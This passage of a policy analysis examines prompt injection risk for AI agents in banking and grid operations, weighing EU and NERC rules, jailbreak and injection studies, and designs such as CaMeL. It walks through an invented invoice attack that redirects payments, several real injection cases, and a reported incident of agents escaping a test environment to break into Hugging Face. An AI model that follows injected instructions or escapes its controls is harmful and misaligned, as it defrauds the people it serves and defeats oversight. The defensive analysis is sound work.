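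As it stands, the maintenance agent would be at Level 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone could interrupt its sessions. Its work isn't one of the scenarios Bisa allows at Level 3, because a vendor bulletin can call for almost any change to almost any device. At Level 2 it could prepare an update for an engineer to approve, which is close to the redesign that the government principles suggest. A later section covers how much protection an engineer's approval gives.

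Current work on language models in grid security is mostly at Level 1. Sandia National Laboratories' attack detection tool also cuts the time to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Sandia will next study how to prevent hallucinations, which could cause the tool to miss a real attack or report a false one. A false alarm from this tool costs staff time to investigate, but a similar error in a system that could disconnect equipment might cause an outage.

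### Three models tested against NERC standards

Even an assistant that only gives advice can help someone break the rules. Hammadia, Rea and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*. They assumed that an authorised user, such as a grid operator, sought advice that would violate NERC's standards. They based the scenarios on nine standards covering emergency operations, transmission operations and critical infrastructure protection.

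The researchers compared a baseline attack with two more elaborate jailbreaks. BitBypass disguises a sensitive word as a string of ones and zeros, and DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction. Across all three methods, 33.1% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | 55.04% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 44.34% |
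| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0% |

DeepInception was the most effective method, succeeding 63.17% of the time across the three models. It never worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its success rate on the other two must have averaged about 95%, assuming each model faced the same number of attempts. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the baseline and BitBypass attacks and succeeded 30.6% of the time. The same two methods succeeded roughly 18% of the time in the first experiment, if all three methods were tried equally often.

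These figures can't be used as injection rates for the maintenance agent, because the study tested jailbreaking by authorised users, not text planted in a document. It also evaluated the models' advice, not actions in a live system. All three models were small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may give very different results.

The test is more relevant to insider threats, which NERC ranked fourth among its 22 risks. CIP-004 is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from grid systems, and a utility might hope that its AI assistant would refuse to help anyone who got through. Two of the three models would have been poor protection. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted every attempt, but the test used three methods, and a determined insider could try others.

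## The case for rules written for agents

Some people think agents need their own rules. Broad duties such as DORA's let each firm decide how much prompt injection risk to accept, and a bank can ignore optional guidance such as the OCC framework. Rules for agents would require a distinct identity for each agent, limits on which actions text from outsiders can trigger, a record of each action and its cause, and a named person responsible for the agent.

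With its own identity, the payments agent would use an account that no clerk or other program shares. Staff could suspend the agent without locking anyone else out, and investigators could tell its changes from a clerk's.

A limit on outsiders' text works differently from a payment limit. The agent could read in an invoice that a supplier had moved to a new bank and prepare the change, but the payment system would block it until someone had confirmed the move through a source the invoice's author didn't control, such as a phone number already on file.

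An ordinary log shows when the agent's account changed the supplier's number. A record of the cause would also list what the agent had read before the change. Investigators couldn't use it to prove which sentence the model acted on, but it would lead them to the invoice, and they could search other invoices for the same hidden paragraph. The named person would decide what the agent may do and would have to explain why one program could both change payee details and release money.

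Only the limit on outsiders' text would reliably have prevented the fraud. The other three would mainly have helped the bank stop it sooner and investigate it afterwards.

### What attorneys general and senators want

On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 US states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa called on Congress to regulate AI immediately. In their letter, they warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security" (quoted in ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

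Their main evidence is the breach of Hugging Face. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), the platform reported an attack by an unknown party on 16 July, and within a week OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that fifteen Republican attorneys general had already written to OpenAI in August. They cited an interim finding of more than 17,000 attacker actions and wrote that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its technology was responsible.

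The breach is a good argument for keeping records of what agents do, because the company running these agents was slow to recognise the breach as their work. It is weaker evidence for the other obligations. The attorneys general blame the breach on the agents' training, which rewards models for reaching goals, rather than on text planted by an outsider. Giving an agent a distinct identity also helps little once it uses stolen credentials, because the victim's log then shows the credentials' owner.

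The attorneys general want five things in any federal law:

- expert-led federal oversight of safety testing
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free of profit pressure
- international cooperation to pace AI development
- no override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal one

These demands are about the companies that develop AI. A bank would benefit if the model it uses resisted injection better, or if it could learn from public findings about an attack on another bank. But none of the demands would determine whether the payments agent may change a supplier's account number. The Trump administration has also rejected calls for federal AI regulation so far, according to Connecticut Daily Intel.

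Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a narrower request on 23 October. In letters to the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, Warren asked them to withdraw recent limits on their own examiners. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* (2026) describes two such limits:

- Under a Federal Reserve policy from September, staff can take enforcement action over "unsafe or unsound" practices only if they see "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's financial condition.
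- Under a joint FDIC and OCC rule, by Warren's account, examiners can act on a cybersecurity weakness only if material financial harm is "likely", rather than "possible" or "plausible".

Warren's request matters for agents, although it did not call for rules on them. Federal model risk guidance no longer covers agents, so examiners depend more on their general power over unsafe practices. Suppose an examiner at the Ohio bank noticed, before the attack, that the payments agent could redirect suppliers' money. A loss of 96,000 euros would not seriously harm a large bank's finances, so the examiner might have no grounds for enforcement.

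Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). As chair, she could hold hearings and advance bills, but she couldn't order the agencies to change their policies.

The most direct request for agent rules came from another Democratic senator. In a June letter to the Treasury secretary, Warner (2026) asked the department to bring banks, customers and others together and develop rules for AI agents in finance. Warner wants agents to owe a "duty of loyalty" to whoever they act for, as a trustee does. An injected action is clearly disloyal, because the agent serves a stranger. But software can't pay damages, so a law would have to place the duty on the firm that runs or supplies the agent. The duty would probably help customers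 whose own agents shop or pay for them the most, because a bank already loses money when its agent pays the wrong account.

### Governing agents as a group

The payments agent combines three jobs, and an obvious precaution is to give them to three separate agents. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue that this may not be enough, because a group of agents can break a rule even though each one passes its own checks. They work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab but write in a personal capacity.

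Their proof uses lending. Leaving out random error, an agent scores each applicant as

score = μ − λs

Here μ is the applicant's estimated creditworthiness, s is the uncertainty of that estimate, and λ is how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty. In an invented example, two applicants have the same estimate of 680, λ is 1 and the pass mark is 650. The first has a long credit history and an s of 10, so the score is 670 and the agent approves the loan. The second has a short history and an s of 40, so the score is 640 and the agent refuses the loan. Each agent passes its own check, which tests only whether it treats equal scores equally. But across the whole bank, people with short histories get fewer loans than equally creditworthy people with long ones.

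The paper lists six ways in which individual checks can fail to protect the system as a whole. The one closest to prompt injection is that "individually valid permissions compose into unauthorized chains of action". If the bank split the payments agent into three, the first agent could read the hidden paragraph and report that the supplier had changed banks. The second could update the supplier's record because the request came from a trusted agent, and the third could pay the account on file. The attacker would get the money without any agent exceeding its permissions. Splitting the jobs therefore helps only if the second agent checks the change independently.

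The authors propose a design called ARIA, which adds controls for the group to the existing checks on each agent. It treats what an agent can do and what it may do as separate matters, so that the bank can withdraw authority while the agent is running. Monitoring compares the group's behaviour with what the bank expects, and one suggested measure is

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when observed and expected behaviour match exactly, and 0 when they do not overlap at all.

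The measure also works for a single agent. Suppose the payments agent makes 200 payments a day and normally sends 2 of them to accounts that changed that day. If the attack raises that number to 14, M₂ falls to about 0.98. An ordinary day with 4 such payments gives about 0.999, so an alarm set at 0.99 would catch the attack without going off on the ordinary day. But the bank has to choose what it counts carefully, because if it tracked only the size of payments, 12 transfers of 8,000 euros might look normal.

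The paper predicts that ARIA will limit harm only if all important actions pass through points where the bank can block them and monitoring is fast enough for the bank to act in time. A daily report would be too slow for the payments agent, which sent 8,000 euros every 15 minutes.

Under ARIA, agents can earn more autonomy by following the rules and lose it by breaking them. This could hurt the bank, because the payments agent, with its clean record on ordinary invoices, might have the most freedom when the hidden paragraph arrives.

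So far the evidence for ARIA consists of two simulations. In one, agents that each followed a local fairness rule still produced unequal lending overall. In the other, comparing observed with expected behaviour gave an earlier warning than waiting for a prohibited outcome, in a scenario built for the purpose. The paper describes ARIA as a research agenda and doesn't claim that any law requires it.

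### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards work

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, described the framework launched on 22 January 2026 as the first of its kind. IMDA, the media and technology regulator, published the current version, 1.5, of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework is guidance for organisations in general and is separate from the AI risk guidelines that Singapore's financial supervisor issued in October.

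The framework asks an organisation to identify in advance a person who will answer for an agent. One of its technical suggestions relevant to prompt injection is to have supervisor agents watch the agents that do the work. This adds a second check, but a supervisor that reads the same invoice as the working agent may follow the same hidden instructions. The supervisor would be safer if it saw only the proposed action and the supplier's existing record.

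The second suggestion, taint tracing, maps how data from untrusted sources moves through a system. A bank using it would mark the invoice and anything derived from it as untrusted. The bank might then find that an account number from the invoice could reach the payment system without being verified.

Using that map to block actions automatically is harder. Once the invoice is in the model's input, it can influence everything the model writes next, so a strict system would mark all of the agent's later output as untrusted and stop legitimate payments too. A workable rule would let untrusted text lead to harmless actions, such as filing an invoice or drafting a payment, and require confirmation for the few actions that could do serious damage.

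Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework adds recommendations and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

The United States is at an earlier stage. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Two related documents requested comments, one on the security of agents by 9 March and the other on their identity and authorisation by 2 April. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) interprets them as a sign that existing frameworks "weren't built to handle" agents, but NIST itself presents the initiative as support for innovation. A request for comments sets no controls, so neither document requires a bank to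 install a defence against injection.

NIST had also proposed "control overlays" for AI in August 2025, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but it is optional for most banks and utilities. A firm that already uses the catalogue would find an overlay easier to adopt than a new set of rules.

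### Objections from regulators

US bank regulators mainly object that rules would quickly become outdated. They excluded agents from the April guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing this fast. The piece argues that banks must face the risks anyway.

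Singapore's IMDA revised its framework within four months of the launch, which partly answers them. But IMDA could do this easily because the framework is voluntary. Binding rules change more slowly. For example, the NERC standards that FERC approved in March 2026 don't become mandatory until July 2028.

Lawmakers could instead write rules that don't depend on the technology. For example, a rule that no outside document may by itself change where a bank sends money would apply equally to a clerk, a script or an agent, and would probably still make sense in 20 years. But it would hardly be a rule about agents, and the case for making a rule specific to agents gets weaker as the rule becomes more durable.

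Regulators also object that new rules would duplicate existing ones. BaFin holds that DORA already contains sufficient requirements for AI systems, and Harker thinks US examiners have the tools they need. This objection is fair for identities and logs, which ordinary security rules already largely cover. It is less convincing for text written by outsiders, because a bank can document its compliance with DORA's broad duties and still let text in an invoice cause an agent to redirect payments.

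A related concern is that one set of rules would not suit every bank. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants boards and managers to actively help prevent cyber incidents, with oversight that varies by a bank's size and complexity. But a bank's size is a poor guide to what its agent can do, which is also a problem with DORA's proportionality principle.

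Opponents also fear that rules would slow useful deployment, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the April exclusion partly because it left room for innovation. But Warner argues that "a lack of regulatory clarity stifles innovation" and leaves banks facing examiners without clear expectations. The British survey gives limited support to both sides. Most firms adopted agents without agent-specific rules, but very few let them act with little human involvement, and the survey can't show whether clearer rules would have changed that.

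### What these texts would add

The Singapore framework, NIST's agent work and ARIA do not bind any bank or utility today, and their ideas would become requirements only if a legislature or supervisor adopted them. The table compares those ideas with existing rules.

| Obligation | Existing rules | What the newer texts add |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Access controls for accounts in general; background checks for people under CIP-004 | NIST's work on identity and authorisation for agents themselves |
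| Limits on outsiders' text | Limits on what an account may do | Singapore's tracing of untrusted data through a system |
| Record of cause | Logs of events and changes | ARIA's aim of tracing a group's joint outcome to someone accountable |
| Named person | Under DORA, a management body responsible for ICT risk as a whole | In Singapore's framework, a person identified in advance for the agent |
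| Control of groups | Under DORA, a list of the links between ICT assets | ARIA's monitoring of combined behaviour, with authority the bank can withdraw |

The limit on outsiders' text, in the second row, would make the most difference for the two example agents. Under existing rules, the maintenance agent has the same permission to open a session whether an engineer or a forged bulletin prompted it. Under the limit, a bulletin alone could lead only to a draft, and the agent would need a separate, trusted instruction to open the session.

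## Whether access rules stop an attack that uses the agent's own permissions

Access rules determine which people and programs may use a system and what they may do in it. They are among the most detailed security rules that apply to the two example agents. Injected actions are an unusual problem for these rules because each action comes from an authorized account and stays within that account's permissions.

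### What the rules require

The detailed rules for the bank in Frankfurt are in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the EU's technical standard under DORA. The closest NIS2 equivalent is the annex to the EU's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. On the North American grid, NERC's *CIP-005-8* covers network connections, and *CIP-007-6* covers accounts and system security. The last column of the table is an inference from the wording of each provision.

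| Provision | What it requires | Threat it seems built for |
|---|---|---|
| DORA standard, Art. 21(a): least privilege | Access only to what a user needs for the work | Snooping staff; a thief with a stolen account |
| Art. 21(b): segregation of duties | No combinations of access rights that could get round controls | Fraud by one insider |
| Arts 20 and 21(c): identity | Identification of people and systems; few shared accounts | Misuse that nobody can trace |
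| Art. 21(f): authentication | Strong methods for remote access, privileged access and critical functions | Stolen or guessed passwords |
| NIS2 annex, point 11 | The same principles, a register of access rights, and separate accounts for administrators | The same, plus takeover of an administrator's account |
| CIP-005-8 | Only needed connections into the protected network; extra checks on people working remotely | An intruder arriving over the network |
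| CIP-007-6 | Authenticated users, no default passwords, action on repeated failed logins, defences against malicious code | Password guessing and malware |

Point 11.4 of the NIS2 annex requires administration systems to be used only for administration and kept separate from other software. The annex binds digital providers, not utilities, but it gives some idea of what the Commission considers good practice. The maintenance agent would be hard to reconcile with point 11.4, because it reads vendors' bulletins and gives orders to an engineering workstation.

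CIP-005-8 is one of the new versions FERC approved in March. Until 2028, utilities that have not adopted it early follow CIP-005-7, which takes the same basic approach. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the new wording allows security models other than a fixed perimeter, but it still relies on the utility to decide which connections to permit.

The optional OCC framework for US banks covers access rules briefly. Morrison Foerster lists identity and access management among the framework's cybersecurity topics, and a bank may record "who or what may invoke" an agent. That record wouldn't have helped against the hidden paragraph, because the bank itself invokes the payments agent whenever an invoice comes in.

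The European texts expressly cover access by systems as well as by people, so a bank can't argue that its agent is exempt. But the guidance on applying such rules is mostly written for human users. In *Access Management*, Texas RE, the grid reliability body for Texas, advises utilities to grant only the access an individual's job requires and to check logs for misuse of credentials. BaFin applies Article 21 to AI mainly by limiting who can reach models, training data and other sensitive data, though it warns in its case study that attackers could reach connected systems through a language model's interface, and mentions suitable access rights as one defence.

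### The attack on the payments agent, step by step

The table follows the invented attack from the first section and shows which control applies at each step.

| Step | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives by email | Scan for malicious code | Finds nothing, because the PDF contains only text |
| The agent opens the invoice | Authentication | Passes, because the agent's credentials are genuine |
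| The language model reads the hidden paragraph | None | The attacker has not requested access to anything |
| The agent connects to the payment system | Network rules | Pass, because the agent uses this connection every day |
| The agent changes the supplier's account number | Least privilege | Passes, because changing payee details is part of its job |
| The agent sends 12 payments of 8,000 euros | Limit of 10,000 euros per payment | Passes each time |
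| The payment system records the changes | Accountability | Correctly names the agent, but not the invoice's author |

None of these controls stops the attack. An alert might, but Article 23 of the DORA standard requires automatic alerts for unusual behaviour only for assets that support critical or important functions, as a minimum, and paying the bank's own suppliers may not be such a function. Article 21 also requires the bank to review access rights at least once a year, but a reviewer who compared the agent's permissions with its job description would find that they matched.

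The grid rules restrict the maintenance agent's access more tightly. Under CIP-005-8, a person who connects remotely to a high- or medium-impact system must go through an intermediate system, a computer between the outside network and the protected one. The person must also log in there with more than one kind of proof. NERC's examples are something the person knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a token, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A utility could give the agent a password and a digital certificate, but these would prove only the agent's identity.

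The utility might also class the agent's session as system-to-system access, which the standard distinguishes from interactive access by a person. The standard requires the intermediate system and the extra proof only for interactive access, so this classification could remove both requirements.

The workstation's log would show a successful login. CIP-007-6 requires alerts for detected malicious code and for logging failures, and a forged bulletin causes neither. At high-impact sites, NERC also requires someone to review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days. A review might eventually reveal an odd session, but a wrongly set relay could trip a line long before then.

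### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on other people's requests. It is "confused" when someone tricks it into using that authority for them.

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from a commercial computer service. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics to a directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the billing records.

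The user had no right to change the billing file, but the system never checked the user's rights. Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the request it was meant for. The compiler would use its own permission to write its statistics and the user's permission to write to the file the user named, so the attempt to overwrite the bills would fail.

This remedy works for a compiler because its programmer knows which file name came from the user. The payments agent's language model receives the bank's instructions and the invoice in one stream, and it can't reliably identify which of them led to a request. Even if the bank knew that a request to change an account number came from the invoice, it would still have to find out whether the supplier really wrote the invoice, because suppliers are entitled to tell the bank about new account numbers.

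A human clerk who pays a forged invoice is also a confused deputy, meaning someone tricked into misusing their own authority. This is why many firms require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes its bank details.

### Known cases

There appears to be no public case of a prompt injection making a bank's agent move money or a utility's agent change equipment. The closest banking example comes from a security test. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their company, Blue41, found in the in-app assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank.

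The attacker in this test sent a customer 0.02 euros and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description. The injected instructions could then make the assistant show the customer a personalised phishing message in the bank's own app. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

Vissers and Van hamme present this as a proof of concept, and it caused no reported loss. Their company sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws. But the mechanism is easy to believe, and the attack broke no access rules. The customer had logged in, the assistant was allowed to read that customer's transactions, and anyone may send a customer two cents.

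In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An outside attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the instructions could make it leak internal information to the attacker, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

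An attack involving Cline, a coding agent, did cause damage. Cline's makers used another AI agent to sort bug reports from strangers. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that text in a report's title could make the sorting agent run an attacker's commands. Days later, someone who had apparently exploited the flaw used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before the makers withdrew it, and it installed a second, unwanted agent on users' computers.

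The sorting agent in that case had no permission to publish software, but the credential could be reached through storage that the sorting process shared with the release process. A bank that splits one agent into several could make the same mistake, for instance by letting a document reader and a payment agent write to the same case notes.

Three cases can't show how common injection is. The lack of a publicly reported loss at a bank is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a bank that paid a forged invoice might record the loss as ordinary supplier fraud. Its logs would contain a valid change and valid payments. To find the hidden paragraph, someone would have to open the PDF and extract its text.

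### A strict reading of least privilege

Supporters of the existing rules can reply that the payments agent should never have passed an access review. On a strict reading, least privilege applies to the whole combination of what an agent reads, what it can reach and what it can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple version of this idea. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

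- It processes input that the operator can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The payments agent has all three. The bank could take away the last one by letting the agent prepare payments but not send them or change payee details. It could instead limit the agent to invoices from a portal where suppliers have to log in, although an attacker might still break into a supplier's account.

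Meta's rule is advice from a technology company and is not binding on banks. Article 21(b) of the DORA standard gives the rule some legal support by requiring banks to prevent combinations of access rights "that may be used to circumvent controls". Accountants have long applied the same principle by stopping one employee from both setting up a payee and paying it. The payments agent can do both, so a supervisor could object to it without mentioning prompt injection.

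Correcting that fault wouldn't be enough. The bank could give payee changes to one agent and payments to another, but as Santander's researchers warn, the hidden paragraph could still pass from agent to agent. The more important combination is reading strangers' text and changing payee details. The wording of Article 21(b) allows a supervisor to argue that access to the mailbox is itself an access right, and that combining it with the right to change payees lets an outsider get round the bank's checks. A bank could answer that the article is about what users may do with their rights, and that nobody has ever treated reading mail as a dangerous permission.

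Least privilege has a similar gap. It limits an agent to what its job requires, but the bank defines the job. If the job is to process suppliers' invoices from start to finish, the agent needs to be able to change account numbers. CIP-005-8 leaves the same choice to the utility, which may permit only "needed" communications and must document the reason, but that reason can be that the agent installs updates. An auditor might object that the agent could draft updates instead of installing them, but the standard doesn't require the utility to choose the less convenient arrangement.

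On balance, the DORA standard gives a supervisor good grounds to require the bank to separate payee changes from payments. It gives weaker grounds to require separating reading from acting, and the NERC standards give hardly any.

### A design that separates reading from acting

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that makes this separation in software. It uses two language models and a conventional program that enforces rules.

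The planning model receives the operator's request but never the untrusted documents, and it writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The reading model reads the documents but has no tools, and can only fill in values the plan needs, such as an amount or a date. The conventional program then carries out the steps. It tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each use of a tool.

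In the payments example, an employee asks the system to process the morning's invoice. The planning model writes a program that extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, looks up the supplier's record and makes one payment. The bank adds a policy that the account number for any payment must come from its own records. When the reading model reaches the hidden paragraph, it may well return the attacker's account number. The enforcing program has recorded that this number came from an invoice, so it rejects it. The paragraph's instruction to make several overdue payments also fails, because the plan contains only one payment and the reading model can't add another.

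The protection therefore depends on the policies, not on either model recognising the attack. If the bank had no rule about amounts, a dishonest supplier could still use a hidden paragraph to make the reading model report 9,500 euros for an invoice of 950, and would receive ten times what it was owed.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks that includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, meaning that the enforcing program is guaranteed to apply its policies whatever the documents contain. An undefended agent completed 84% and processed only a little over a third as much text. The guarantee doesn't depend on which language models the system uses, but the completion rates come from models available in 2025, and the gap might be smaller with newer ones.

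The tasks that agents can no longer do tend to be those where the next step depends on what a document says. This is a minor problem for invoices, which nearly all call for the same few steps. It is a serious problem for the maintenance agent, because a plan written before anyone has read a vendor's bulletin can't specify the change the bulletin calls for. The agent could still draft updates but not apply them, and applying them was the reason for giving it access to the workstation.

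### What would settle the legal question

An official interpretation would settle the question most directly. The European Supervisory Authorities answer public questions about DORA, and a bank could ask whether Article 21(b) covers an agent that reads outsiders' documents and can change payee details. If the answer were yes, banks would have to split the two functions or add an equivalent safeguard, though probably not CaMeL in particular. For the grid, NERC could clarify whether a session opened by an agent counts as interactive access, and whether a connection is "needed" if an engineer could make it instead of the agent.

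Evidence about cost would also matter, because DORA's duties are proportionate. AgentDojo's tasks are simulated, so they can't show how many genuine invoices a separated design would hold up in an accounts department. Suppose a bank processes 40,000 invoices a year. If the design stopped 1% of them for a manual check, staff would have 400 to check, fewer than two per working day, and the bank would struggle to explain why it hadn't adopted the design. If it stopped 20%, they would have 8,000, about 32 per working day, and the bank could reasonably look for something cheaper. A bank could measure this without risk by running the design alongside its existing process for a few months.

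Enforcement would be the hardest test of Article 21's wording, and the most informative case would involve a bank that had followed its own access policy exactly, reviewed the agent's permissions on time, and still paid an attacker. If the supervisor found a breach in that case, banks would know that the article restricts what an agent may read as well as what it may do. If the supervisor found no breach, those who want rules written for agents would have a concrete example of an attack that the existing rules don't cover.

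## Whether testing can show that an agent resists injection

A bank that lets an agent read invoices and change payee details needs evidence that the agent won't follow hidden instructions. The agent's past work provides very little such evidence, so outcomes analysis, one of the three parts of validation, suits agents poorly. Testers learn more by sending the agent hostile documents. DORA and the NERC standards require security tests. Two public competitions alone drew about two million attempts to mislead language models. The results are useful for comparing models, but a bank can't conclude from them that its own agent is safe.

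### The tests the rules require

DORA's Articles 24 to 27, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman as *Chapter IV*, set the testing rules for European financial firms. All but the smallest must run a testing programme. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. CIP-010 requires vulnerability assessments on the North American grid. The intervals below come from CIP-010-4, which utilities follow until they adopt CIP-010-5.

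| Rule | What the firm must test | Minimum frequency | What it must do with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA Arts 24 and 25 | ICT systems that support critical or important functions | Yearly | Remedy every problem and confirm that the remedy worked |
| DORA Arts 26 and 27 | Critical or important functions, at the firms supervisors select | Every three years | Send the supervisor a summary and a plan for repairs |
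| CIP-010, paper or active assessment | High- and medium-impact systems | Every 15 months | Write an action plan and track it |
| CIP-010, active assessment | High-impact systems | Every 36 months, and before most new devices go live | Write an action plan and track it |

The threat-led test is the most demanding. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* shows that it takes place on live production systems. The European Union's technical standard for these tests follows TIBER-EU, a method that European central banks already used. According to an unofficial guide, *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, the testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report within another four. A ten-week window covers the defenders' report and a joint exercise in which both sides review the attack.

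Twelve weeks would give good testers time to try forged invoices on the payments agent. But the test covers critical or important functions, and paying the bank's own suppliers may not be one. Testers also try to stay unnoticed, so they couldn't send thousands of invoices.

CIP-010's assessments are less relevant to injection. A paper assessment reviews documents and settings, and an active one scans systems for open network ports and known software flaws. A scan of the engineering workstation would find nothing wrong, because a forged bulletin can mislead the agent without an open port or a flaw in the workstation's software.

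### Repairing a weakness and testing again

Both sets of rules assume that a firm can lastingly fix or reduce the weaknesses a test finds. Article 24(5) of DORA requires firms to confirm that weaknesses are "fully addressed", and CIP-010 requires a plan to "remediate or mitigate" them. That assumption is sound for an unpatched web server. Once the bank installs the patch, the attack fails however often the testers repeat it.

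Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The Record quoted the agency's author as calling it a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

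Even a simple retest is hard to interpret, because an attack can fail by chance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, but not always. If an attack works half the time, it has an even chance of failing a single retest even when nobody has repaired anything. It would fail five retests in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures are much better evidence of a repair than one. They are still evidence only about that wording of the attack, and an attacker can write a different one.

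A bank can meet the "fully addressed" requirement without changing the model. If testers get the payments agent to redirect a supplier's money, the bank can remove the agent's permission to change payee details. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but that attack would no longer work.

### What public competitions have measured

Dziemian and colleagues work mostly at the security company Gray Swan AI and at AI developers, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes also took part. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a harmless job, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the attacker write part of what the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent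 took that action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

About 3% of injection attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For all the models, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were apparently not running out of ideas.

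Tool-using agents, the group closest to the payments agent, failed in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. The 4.82% covers tool scenarios in shopping, healthcare and home automation as well as finance.

The paper treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's task. But real attackers may also be more motivated than the participants, which could raise the rates. The prize pool was $40,000, less than half of what the attacker takes from the payments agent in three hours.

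An earlier competition had produced much worse results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Attacks from a selected set nearly always succeeded against most models within ten tries. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 tries on a later benchmark.

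The 27.1% isn't directly comparable to the 3% from 2026, though. The earlier competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, so its published rates must count something other than single attempts. Models have improved a great deal, but the difference between these two percentages doesn't measure how much.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, describes another contest that included banking tasks. It was built on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that researchers also used to test CaMeL. Competitors attacked ten models and five defences. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, much as the payments agent might pay a genuine invoice and also pay the attacker. There appears to be no public test of an agent handling a bank's own supplier payments, so any injection rate given for the payments agent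 comes from tests on other kinds of work.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies that used adaptive attacks. Zhan and colleagues got past all eight published defences they tried against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues had success rates above 90% against twelve published defences. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have beaten defences whose originally reported attack success rate was zero.

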